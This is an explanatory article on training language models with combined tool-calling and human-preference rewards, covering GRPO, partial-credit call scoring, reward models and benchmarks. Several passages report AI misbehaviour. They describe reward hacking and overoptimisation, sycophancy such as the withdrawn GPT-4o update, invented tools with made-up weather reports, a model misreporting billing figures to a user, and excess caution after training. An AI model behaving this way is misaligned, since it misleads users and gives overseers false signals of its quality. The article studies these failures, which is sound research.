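# Tool-calling correctness and human preference as joint training rewards for language models

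## What does it mean to train one model on both tool use and human preference?

A large language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of writing, and later training shapes how it behaves in a product. Some of this later training teaches the model to use tools, which means sending correctly written requests to other software so that it can check a calendar, query a database or issue a refund. Some teaches it to answer in ways that people like. Developers usually score tool use with a rule that compares the model's request with a known correct one, and answers with a second model fitted to human judgements. The same weights (the numbers that determine what the model writes) have to serve both aims, and the two scores can favour different responses.

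Suppose a user writes: "Get us a table at Trattoria Lucia this Friday at seven in the evening, two people, somewhere quiet if they have it." The model has access to a booking function. Its first output is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments:

```
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "arguments": {
    "restaurant": "Trattoria Lucia",
    "date": "2026-10-09",
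    "time": "19:00",
    "party_size": 2,
    "seating_request": "quiet"
  }
}
```

The model only writes this text and does not run anything. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how the application sends the model a request and a list of available tools, receives the tool call, executes the code and sends the output back. The model then writes a final response or makes further calls. Here the restaurant's system might return a confirmation and a note that the quiet back room is full, and the user would read something like: "You have a table for two at Trattoria Lucia on Friday at 7 pm. The back room is full that evening, so you'll be in the main room. I can look for somewhere quieter if you'd rather."

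Software has to parse the tool call, and one wrong digit in the time can spoil the user's evening. The user reads the message but normally never sees the call, and cares whether the message is clear, reasonably short and honest about the back room.

### One step of training

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback, describes the basic loop: the model generates responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. A rule can replace the reward model. Much of the work on combining several rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this loop, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems.

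GRPO starts from a prompt, such as the restaurant request, and samples a group of attempts from the model. Each attempt is a rollout: one complete response, or one complete sequence of actions where the task takes several. Sampling involves chance, so one rollout may book the right table while another gets the hour wrong. A reward function then gives every rollout a number. GRPO turns these numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than the others for the same prompt:

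$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so its rewards provide no training signal.

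The weight update comes last. Lambert writes its core as the direction in which the weights would have to move to make a response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. When that number is the advantage, a positive value makes the rollout more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. GRPO limits the size of the change by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) and by penalising drift away from a reference copy of the model.

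An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with an additional model, typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the group's average reward instead. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question, while Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled only four in the tool-calling runs for *GDPO*, which makes the average a noisier estimate of the expected reward.

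In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout in the restaurant example contains a faulty call followed by a well-written message, the update makes both more likely or both less likely, so it cannot reinforce the message while discouraging the call.

### Adding a second reward

A developer who wants two qualities at once will usually add the two scores before computing any advantage. With a tool-correctness reward for the call and a preference reward for how much people would like the response, the total is a weighted sum:

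$$r_i = w_{\text{tool}}\, r_i^{\text{tool}} + w_{\text{pref}}\, r_i^{\text{pref}}$$

The developer sets the reward weights $w$ according to how much each quality matters to them, and the GRPO formula treats the total as a single reward. The invented numbers below illustrate this for four rollouts of the restaurant request.

| Rollout | Tool reward | Preference reward | Advantage, tool reward alone | Advantage, preference reward alone | Advantage, sum with weights 1 and 1 | Advantage, sum with weights 1 and 2 |
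|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right call, curt message | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.85 | +0.33 | −0.12 |
| B: right call, clear message | 1 | 0.8 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +1.31 | +1.27 |
| C: books 7 am, warm message | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | +1.13 | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| D: wrong restaurant, rambling message | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.47 | −1.50 |

B scores highest and D lowest under either set of weights, but the weights determine whether training encourages A or C. With equal weights, training mildly encourages A, the curt but correct booking, and mildly discourages C, the charming but incorrect booking for seven in the morning. Doubling the preference weight reverses both effects, so the model learns to write a little more like C.

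### Same response, or only the same weights

Rollouts A and C show reward conflict, in which a single rollout has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. This can happen because different reward signals can each produce their own advantages from the same group of rollouts, as *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how common conflict is with a conflict ratio, the fraction of rollouts whose advantages differ in sign, counting an advantage of exactly zero as neutral. The ratio in the table is one half.

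They worry that opposing advantages can cancel. Some methods, including GDPO, normalise each reward separately and then add the resulting advantages. With equal weights, A's advantages of +1.00 for tool use and −0.85 for preference sum to +0.15, a weak signal even though A was far from the group average on both rewards. Conflict also depends on the other rollouts in the group. A's message is below average only because B and C wrote better ones. In a group of even curter rollouts, the same text would have a positive preference advantage, and the two rewards would no longer conflict.

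Two rewards can conflict only if they score the same response, and in many training sets they never do. A developer may collect function-calling problems with reference calls but no human judgements, and separately collect requests for advice or explanation that involve no tools. The training run mixes the two, and each prompt gets only its own kind of reward. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a document-parsing system. A "reward router" sends each rollout to the reward function for its task, and normalisation within each group keeps the advantages comparable across tasks. Each rollout's advantage comes from only one task, so the tasks cannot conflict in the sense just defined.

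Training on tool use and training on human preference can still interfere with each other, because every update changes the same model weights. Cross-task interference occurs when training on one kind of prompt worsens behaviour on another kind. DeepSeekMath reports a clear example, although it comes from the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from text without rewards. The team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. After the mathematics stage, the share of problems the model solved had fallen from 25.0% to 12.2% on HumanEval and from 40.0% to 17.0% on MBPP, two coding benchmarks.

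Mixing the two kinds of data in a single stage preserved the coding skill, with scores of 29.3% and 39.4%. However, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mixed model scored 17.6% without tools, against 21.9% for the model trained on code first and mathematics second. The team conjectured that a model this small lacks the capacity to absorb both at once. If so, mixing should hurt larger models less, but the experiment did not test this. Coding and mathematics are also only an analogy for tool calls and preferred answers.

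A developer can address reward conflict by changing how the training method combines advantages within a group. That will do little for two tasks that share no prompts, where the more obvious options are to change the data mixture, the order of the training stages or the model size.

### What counts as a trade-off

The two rewards can conflict on some rollouts without forcing the model to give up one quality to gain the other. Rollout B has both a correct call and a good message, and training could produce more rollouts like it. Claiming a trade-off requires a stricter definition of the term, which can be found in the literature on multi-objective optimisation.

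One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. B dominates A because their calls are equally correct and B's message scores higher. B does not dominate C because C's message scores higher than B's (0.9 against 0.8). Whole models can be compared in the same way, and *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) defines a Pareto-optimal model as one that no other model dominates. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results in which no reward can rise without another falling.

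Suppose a model starts at 55% tool-calling accuracy, and people prefer its answers to those of a fixed rival in 50% of comparisons. Three training runs with different reward weights take these figures to (65, 56), (70, 52) and (62, 60). All three runs improve on the starting model in both measures, so a developer faces a trade-off only when choosing among them. Going from (62, 60) to (70, 52), for example, gains eight points of accuracy and loses eight points of preference. Even that trade-off is provisional, since a better training method might reach (72, 61), which beats all three runs on both measures and would show that none of them was on the Pareto front.

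A model far from the Pareto front can still improve on every reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) explains that when a model is trained on several reward models, rewards can improve together in poor regions, but close to the optimum, improving one often means lowering another. The paper also reports an example of this trade-off, in which training only on the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a caption, raised the measures of fit but lowered the measures of human preference.

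If every reward weight is positive, a model that maximises the weighted sum must lie on the Pareto front, because improving one reward without lowering another would raise the sum further. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) state this result in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, along with its exception: a reward with a weight of zero might still be improvable without lowering the others. A developer could therefore, in principle, trace at least part of the front by training one model for each setting of the weights, but training rarely finds the true maximum, and each setting requires a full run.

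To show a trade-off between tool-calling correctness and human preference, experimenters must measure both on the same model while varying the balance between them. *GD2PO* covers both tool calling and preference-style rewards, but in separate runs on different models. Its main tool-calling results come from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B, while its main helpfulness and safety results come from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. There is no measurement of how the tool-calling runs affected the helpfulness of the first three models.

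Liu, Dong and colleagues come closer to the right design in one of their mathematics experiments. They kept the weight on correct answers at 1, trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model with length-reward weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and measured accuracy and overlong responses each time. Varying the weight this way can reveal a trade-off, but they compared accuracy with brevity and did not ask people which answers they preferred.

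### Three things that papers call "human preference"

That last gap is easy to miss, because researchers apply the word "preference" to quite different things.

In the most literal sense, a preference reward comes from comparisons. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict such choices. The model's score for a new response approximates what those people tended to favour, but the model has no specific information about the person who wants a quiet table. The "useful" and "harmless" scores in *GD2PO* are preference rewards in the sense that they come from learned reward models, which rate the text of a response without checking it against a reference.

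In a second use, "preference" means what one user has asked for. Lee and colleagues write the user's wishes into the prompt as percentages, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a single model to follow whatever mixture it is given. The "preference" in their paper is the list of weights that multiply the rewards. Two users can state opposite mixtures and both be served well, which is impossible if one average score represents everyone. The diner's "somewhere quiet if they have it" is a preference of this kind, stated in ordinary words instead of percentages.

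The loosest use of "preference" covers auxiliary rewards, such as rule-based scores for format, length or cost. The abstract of *GDPO* describes training with multiple rewards, "each capturing a distinct preference". The paper's tool-calling experiment uses two. One scores the model's calls against reference calls on a scale from −3 to 3. The other is 1 if the output has the required structure with all fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. Neither score uses human judgements of the responses.

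Auxiliary rewards for format and length reflect what a developer chose to encourage and don't measure what readers like. There is a case for loosely calling them human preference, since developers do want well-formed output and a product breaks without it. But developers choose differently. The length reward in the *GDPO* mathematics runs rewards responses of at most 4,000 tokens, while the one in the *GD2PO* tool-calling runs encourages longer reasoning. Both choices may be sensible, since the tasks differ. A format reward would give full marks to rollout C because its request is well-formed, even though it asks for a table at seven in the morning.

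## How is a tool call scored, and how is a response scored for human preference?

In the restaurant example, a correct call earned 1 and an incorrect call earned 0. Much of the research on combining rewards uses a scale that also gives partial credit to a partly correct call. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) proposed this scale. *GDPO* (Liu and colleagues) adopted it for its tool-calling runs, and *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used it in a study of how to weight rewards.

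### Comparing a call with a reference

The score requires a set of reference calls $G$ that are correct for the prompt. The model's own calls $P$ earn points for function names, argument names and argument values:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{G_j \in G} \frac{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cap \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}{|\mathrm{keys}(G_j) \cup \mathrm{keys}(P_j)|}$$

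$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{G_j \in G}\ \sum_{k \in \mathrm{keys}(G_j)} \mathbb{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

$N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of function names in the reference and in the model's output. The keys of a call are its argument names, such as `date`. The first two formulas divide the number of names found in both the reference and the output by the number found in either, and the third counts the argument values that match exactly. When a prompt needs several calls, the software pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the highest score.

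The best pairing earns $R_{\max}$ points. The most that any output could earn is $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |\mathrm{keys}(G_j)|$, which is one point for the function names, one per call for the argument names and one for each value. A final step stretches the result to a range from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Suppose the reference call has three arguments and books Trattoria Lucia for two people on Friday, and the model's call is identical except that it books Saturday. The model's call earns one point for the function name, one for the argument names and two of the three points for values. With 4 points out of 5, its reward is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. A perfect call earns 3, and a response with no call earns −3. The total training reward also includes a format reward of 0 or 1, so it ranges from −3 to 4 and depends mostly on correctness.

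A reward of 1.8 looks generous for a booking that leaves two people without a table on Friday, but the formula counts matching parts without weighting them by importance. The reward also depends on how many other arguments the call has. The fuller call shown earlier, with a time and a request for a quiet seat, has five arguments and a maximum of 7 points, so the same mistake about the day leaves a higher reward of 2.14. Most diners would prefer a call that gets the day right but omits the seating request. That call earns only 1.97, because the omission loses one point for the value and a fifth of a point for the argument names.

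The reward also penalizes a date that is one day off as much as a date that is one year off. The published formula compares function names as sets, so a second, unwanted booking made with the same function would not lower the score unless the code counts repeats. The model's text to the user must appear in the right place to pass the format check, but its content doesn't affect the score.

### What partial credit does in training

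Under GRPO, a reward of 1.8 can either encourage or discourage the wrong-day booking, depending on the other rewards in the group. The next table shows the advantage of a wrong-day rollout in three invented groups of four, under the partial-credit reward and an all-or-nothing reward that gives 1 for a perfect call and 0 otherwise. All the rollouts pass the format check.

| Group of four rollouts | Wrong-day advantage, partial credit | Wrong-day advantage, all or nothing |
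|---|---|---|
| Three correct, one wrong day | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong day, one with no call | +0.39 | −0.58 |
| Three wrong day, one with no call | +0.58 | 0 |

Partial credit makes no difference in the first group, because normalisation removes the scale and leaves only two levels of reward. It helps in the third group, where no rollout is correct and the all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal, while partial credit at least teaches the model to attempt the booking. It does harm in the second group, where the rollout with no call lowers the average so much that training makes the wrong-day bookings more likely, even though the group also contains a correct call.

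Researchers disagree about how strict the score should be. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts ToolRL, which adds up partial credit, with Tool-N1, which keeps the reward binary, and Tool-Zero, which changes the strictness during training. *SpaceTools* (2025) uses a binary reward for a baseline, giving a call 1 only if the format, the function name and all the arguments match the reference. *ToolSample* (2025) scores calls much as ToolRL does but states explicitly that argument names count only when the function name is correct.

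Qian and colleagues tested the effect of strictness by training the same models with four versions of the correctness reward. The strictest gave credit only if the entire set of calls matched the reference. All three models had higher overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark, with the original partial-credit version than with the strictest one. Accuracy was 46.2% against 36.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 44.1% against 36.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 53.0% against 51.4% for Qwen2.5 3B. They don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the last gap may be noise.

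The strict reward hurt the two weaker models in different ways. The small Qwen model still wrote calls with the right structure on the benchmark's simpler problems (76.4%, against 78.0% with partial credit), but its accuracy in making no call when none of the available tools suited the request fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. The Llama model held back from making calls about as often under both rewards, but its accuracy on the simpler problems fell from 74.4% to 52.0%. The experiment supports partial credit for small models but doesn't establish a single reason why it works.

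### The training examples and the two benchmarks

The ToolRL training set has about 4,000 examples. Half come from ToolACE, where the model has to learn when to call a tool and when to answer directly. A thousand come from Hammer, with function and argument names randomised so that the model has to read each tool's description instead of relying on a familiar name. The last thousand come from xLAM, where one turn may need several calls. Qian and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from more data of the same kind.

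They also split longer tasks into single steps and put the earlier dialogue into the prompt. Each training example therefore starts from a history in the dataset, and the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. This may partly explain why its performance in longer conversations stayed poor. After training, accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks was 2.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.8% for the 3-billion model and 18.1% for the 7-billion model.

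BFCL covers single calls, several calls at once, conversations that need calls over many turns, and requests that should trigger no call. From its fourth version, He and colleagues used 1,381 "live" cases, which come from user submissions, 1,150 "non-live" cases and 800 multi-turn cases. For multi-turn tasks, the benchmark checks the state that the calls leave behind and the responses they return, so the score depends less on matching a reference call than the ToolRL reward does.

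API-Bank tests a model on 73 tools through dialogues at three levels of difficulty. API-Bank and BFCL can show quite different results from the same training run. ToolRL training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's BFCL accuracy from 42.0% to 58.4%, but its API-Bank accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.7%. On API-Bank's hardest level, its accuracy fell from 44.3% to 38.2%.

Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. Three teams trained the same two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on the same 4,000 examples and the same rewards, and reported these overall BFCL accuracies:

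| Team and BFCL version | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, version 3 | 19.4% | 46.2% | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, version 3, mean of five training runs | 17.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 39.2% |
| He and colleagues, version 4 | 31.3% | 32.6% | 34.6% | 36.3% |

The gain for the smaller model is 27 points in one paper, 12 in another and about 1 in the third. These gains differ partly because the *GDPO* figure is a plain average of the live, non-live and multi-turn scores, while the *SAW* figure is close to an average weighted by the number of cases. Averaging can't explain the whole gap, since non-live accuracy after training is near 78% in the first paper and below 40% in the other two. Comparisons between training methods are safer within one paper than across papers, and a difference of one or two points deserves caution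 in either case.

Neither benchmark asks whether a person would like the reply.

### From human choices to a number

A preference reward needs no reference answer, only people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model fitted to those choices is often a language model altered so that it outputs a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

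$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person shown prompt $x$ prefers response $y_a$ to response $y_b$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the restaurant example, the clear message in rollout B had a preference reward of 0.8, and the curt message in rollout A had 0.2. If these were Bradley-Terry scores, the gap of 0.6 would mean about 65% of people prefer B.

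Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$ over the dataset. If 80% of annotators preferred B to A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. The gap reflects how often people agreed, so a slight improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a large one that divides opinion.

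This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The shift wouldn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group average. A tool call that matches its reference earns the maximum score of 3, but a Bradley-Terry score has no upper limit, so training will keep pushing the model toward text that raises it.

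### How the score can rise without a better response

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and picks up whatever features separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones. If thorough answers tended to win and also tended to be long, the model may reward length itself. This does little harm while the model scores responses like those in its training data. But reinforcement learning changes the responses, and over hundreds of steps it in effect searches for features that the reward model overvalues.

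In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimising responses against a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

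Length is the best-documented example of such a feature. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement they got from learned reward models. Qian and colleagues ran a related test on tool calling, without human judgements, by adding an auxiliary reward for longer reasoning before the call. The Qwen models' reasoning grew longer as intended, but BFCL accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 53.0% to 48.9% for the 3-billion one. The Llama model gained slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%.

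Flattery is harder to remove, because people may prefer it when they choose between responses. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

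A developer can detect this kind of failure only with a measure that wasn't used in training. He and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and from 0 to 10 for conciseness. The combined score rose from 14.7 to as much as 19.1 out of 20. They used the same scoring procedure for the training reward and the final evaluation, so the rise could mean that the summaries got better or only that they more closely matched what Gemini scores highly.

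In tool use, a preference reward is also weak because the text annotators read may not show whether the call was correct. "You have a table for two on Friday" is a pleasing message whether the call booked Friday or Saturday. Unless annotators see the call and know what it should have contained, a reward model cannot learn from their choices to tell the two cases apart.

### A reward model for tool calls

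Reference-based scoring doesn't work for requests that have no reference call. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit in *One Model to Critique Them All* with ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge tool calls. ToolRM reads a conversation and two candidate responses, writes an evaluation and picks the better response. Its training data are formatted like preference data, but every winner was selected by rules rather than by people.

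The team took conversations from seven public tool-calling datasets and had five language models propose alternative responses. A rule scored each response against the reference, giving 0 if the number of calls was wrong or if any call was an exact duplicate. Otherwise, it matched each reference call with the most similar call to the same function and computed the share of arguments that agreed in name and value, ignoring capitalization. The table applies this rule, the ToolRL formula and the all-or-nothing reward to the three-argument restaurant booking.

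| Response | ToolRL (−3 to 3) | ToolRM's labelling rule (0 to 1) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong day | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Party size left out | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correct call and a second booking for Saturday | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No call | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The rules agree on the correct call but differ on most other cases. ToolRM's rule scores the double booking as low as making no booking, while the published ToolRL formula gives it full marks. If the wrong-day call were paired with the call that omits the party size, ToolRL would pick a clear winner, but ToolRM's rule would find none and exclude the pair from the dataset.

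Li and colleagues then discarded prompts that all five models had answered perfectly, which offered nothing to compare, and prompts that none had answered perfectly, since the reference might be wrong. From the rest they selected 30,000 pairs of responses, favouring complex calls and balancing the sources and the size of the score gaps. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for picking the response with the higher rule score. An earlier version, trained to predict the rule score of a single response, learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls. The team called this reward hacking, because the model earned reward without doing the intended task.

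The judges were tested on 2,983 pairs built from BFCL, which had been kept out of the training data. The best ToolRM model picked the right response in 71.9% of pairs, up from 57.6% before training, compared with 64.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Two general reward models that output a single score, InternLM2-7B-Reward and a Skywork model, came close at 71.2% and 70.2% without special training on tool calls. Both beat ToolRM on the multi-turn pairs, with 61.2% and 59.8% against 52.1%.

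The comparison somewhat favours these two models. Judges that write an evaluation were given each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing would achieve this a quarter of the time, whereas a model that scores each response separately would be right half the time by chance. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary preference data contain some information about whether a tool call is correct.

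ToolRM also helped a second model make better tool calls. When it chose among 16 responses to each of 823 tasks from another benchmark, ACEBench, accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with a single response and 1.3 points higher than when the same judge chose without ToolRM training. When it wrote criticism for the model to act on, accuracy rose by 11.4 points, compared with 9.4 points when the judge did so without that training. Using ToolRM as the reward in a long training run would be a harder test than these experiments, because the model being trained could learn to exploit its errors.

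No person chose between ToolRM's training pairs, so the evidence doesn't support the paper's conclusion that its rewards align with human preferences. ToolRM also has no other source from which to learn what the labelling rule misses, such as that some arguments matter more than others. It can score a call for a new request without a reference, but it learned what counts as a good call from references.

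### Checklists judged by a language model

A task that takes many calls may have several acceptable routes to the same result, and a reference sequence would penalise all but one. Scale, a company that sells training data, tried a checklist instead. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving databases, calendars, email and similar services. Each task came with a rubric listing specific things a successful attempt should do, which Scale divided into essential and optional items.

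Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the model's calls and outputs and marked each item as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential items passed, so three out of five earned 0.6. As in ToolRL, the reward gave partial credit because GRPO needs rewards to differ within a group. Dumitru and colleagues say that more than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task, and that rewarding only complete success would have left most groups with all zeros.

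On MCP Atlas, a benchmark that also uses rubrics, the model's coverage, described as the share of rubric items it addresses, rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The pass rate rose from 15.8% to 31.9% at a threshold of 0.5, and from 7.7% to 17.3% at 0.75. The trained model also repeated fewer calls and more often recognised when it had finished.

Scale compares the trained model only with the original, not with one trained on the same tasks using a different reward. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the rubric and how much from 3,000 well-matched examples. Scale has a commercial interest in the answer, since the article ends by inviting readers to ask about the dataset.

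A rubric can cover things a reference call cannot, including the final message. But the reward depends on what the rubric's writers thought to include and on whether the judge applies it correctly, and a rubric of necessary steps does not measure whether anyone would like the answer. In an example from the article's appendix, a user asked for figures on billing complaints and customer feedback for a business review. The model made 14 tool calls, including several sensible lookups of support tickets, and searched a stock-market service for the feedback data. It then told the user that billing tickets had fallen by 100%, although customers had opened 15 of them that month. Any essential rubric items that the lookups satisfied would still have added to its reward.

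## When would people prefer a response that the tool-calling score marks down?

People sometimes prefer a low-scoring response because the score is faulty and penalises an action that was right for the request. In other cases the score works as intended, but the user wants something it does not measure, such as a quicker answer or a chance to change their mind. A developer needs to know which is happening, because changing the reward weights cannot repair a faulty score, while the trade-off between saving the user's time and avoiding a small risk of error remains even with a better reference call.

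When the tool-calling and preference scores rank two responses differently, imagine a scorer that knows every acceptable way to handle the request, and a user who sees the call, its result and the message. If they would still disagree, correctness and preference are different aims in that case. If they would agree, at least one of the scores used in training is faulty.

### The request leaves out a detail

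Suppose a user writes, "Book Trattoria Lucia for two on Friday," and the booking function also requires a time. One rollout replies, "What time would you like?" Another books the table for 8 p.m. without asking. The reference call has 7 p.m., because whoever wrote the training example had that time in mind. The ToolRL formula gives the guess 5 of 6 possible points, which converts to a reward of 2. The question gets −3 because it contains no call.

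Most diners would prefer the response that asks for the time to the one that makes it up. A preference reward learned from people who noticed the made-up time would also score the question higher. The tool score is faulty here because asking was the correct next step. Li and colleagues' labelling rule for ToolRM has a different fault. It gives a response full marks whenever neither the response nor the reference contains a call, whether the text asks for the time, refuses to help or announces a booking that does not exist.

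*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a test in which a follow-up question can be the right response. For each of 3,652 questions, a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, saying that it cannot answer, and answering directly. Every question needs a tool, so any direct answer must be made up. To create requests with missing information, the team took requests from BFCL and had another language model rewrite each one to leave out a required argument.

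Being better at writing tool calls did not guarantee better decisions about when to make them. GPT-4o scored 79.8% for correct calls on BFCL, compared with 63.8% for GPT-4 Turbo, but on a 300-question sample of When2Call it scored 61.3%, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The team then trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in three ways. The baseline models learned from ordinary tool-calling examples. Supervised training added When2Call questions with the correct answers to imitate. Preference training started with the baseline models and used reward-aware preference optimization to train them on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. In the table, macro F1 averages performance over the kinds of answer, so a model that never declines scores poorly.

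| Model and training | When2Call macro F1 | Chose a call although it had no tools | Correct calls on BFCL | Correctly made no call on BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, supervised | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, supervised | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
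| 8B, preference | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Supervised training taught both models to avoid unnecessary calls, but it lowered their accuracy on requests that needed a call by 6.2 and 4.7 points. Preference training reduced the loss to 3.9 points for the smaller model and removed it for the larger one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because half of the preference data contrasted a correct call with a damaged one, and that half may explain why accuracy fell less. The preferences also came from how the team built the questions, not from people's choices.

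Ross and colleagues also say that the excess caution got worse when a round of training for general helpfulness followed the supervised stage, though they give no figures.

A developer can reward questions by using a written question as the reference answer for prompts with missing information, as *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Its labelling instructions also warn against choosing a question as a cautious default. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule, under which an agent should act if one action suits everything the user might have meant, and ask if each possible meaning is feasible but no single action suits them all. For example, if Trattoria Lucia has only one sitting on Fridays, the model can book without asking about the time.

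Current agents often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer for simulated users, recorded 609 questions on tasks where users had left out some requirements. Only 24% were about an omitted requirement, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Asking more questions doesn't reliably help either. In *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), task success changed by less than two points when agents were prompted to ask simulated users five times as often after a gap in a reply. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A preference reward that simply favoured questions would therefore be faulty too.

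### None of the tools fits

The user now asks, "Will it rain on Friday evening? We'd like the terrace." The model has only the booking function. In one rollout, it replies that it cannot check the forecast. In another, it writes a call to a weather function that doesn't exist and reports a dry evening.

If the training set contains this prompt with an empty reference, the honest answer gets the higher tool score and is also the one the user prefers. The score and the user's preference diverge when training rewards calls on other prompts and the habit spreads to this one, which is a form of cross-task interference. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured this interference with requests that each needed one particular tool out of 296. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. A language model judged whether the response invented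 a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The team used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a separate set of tool-use tasks and then tried two remedies.

| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
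| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

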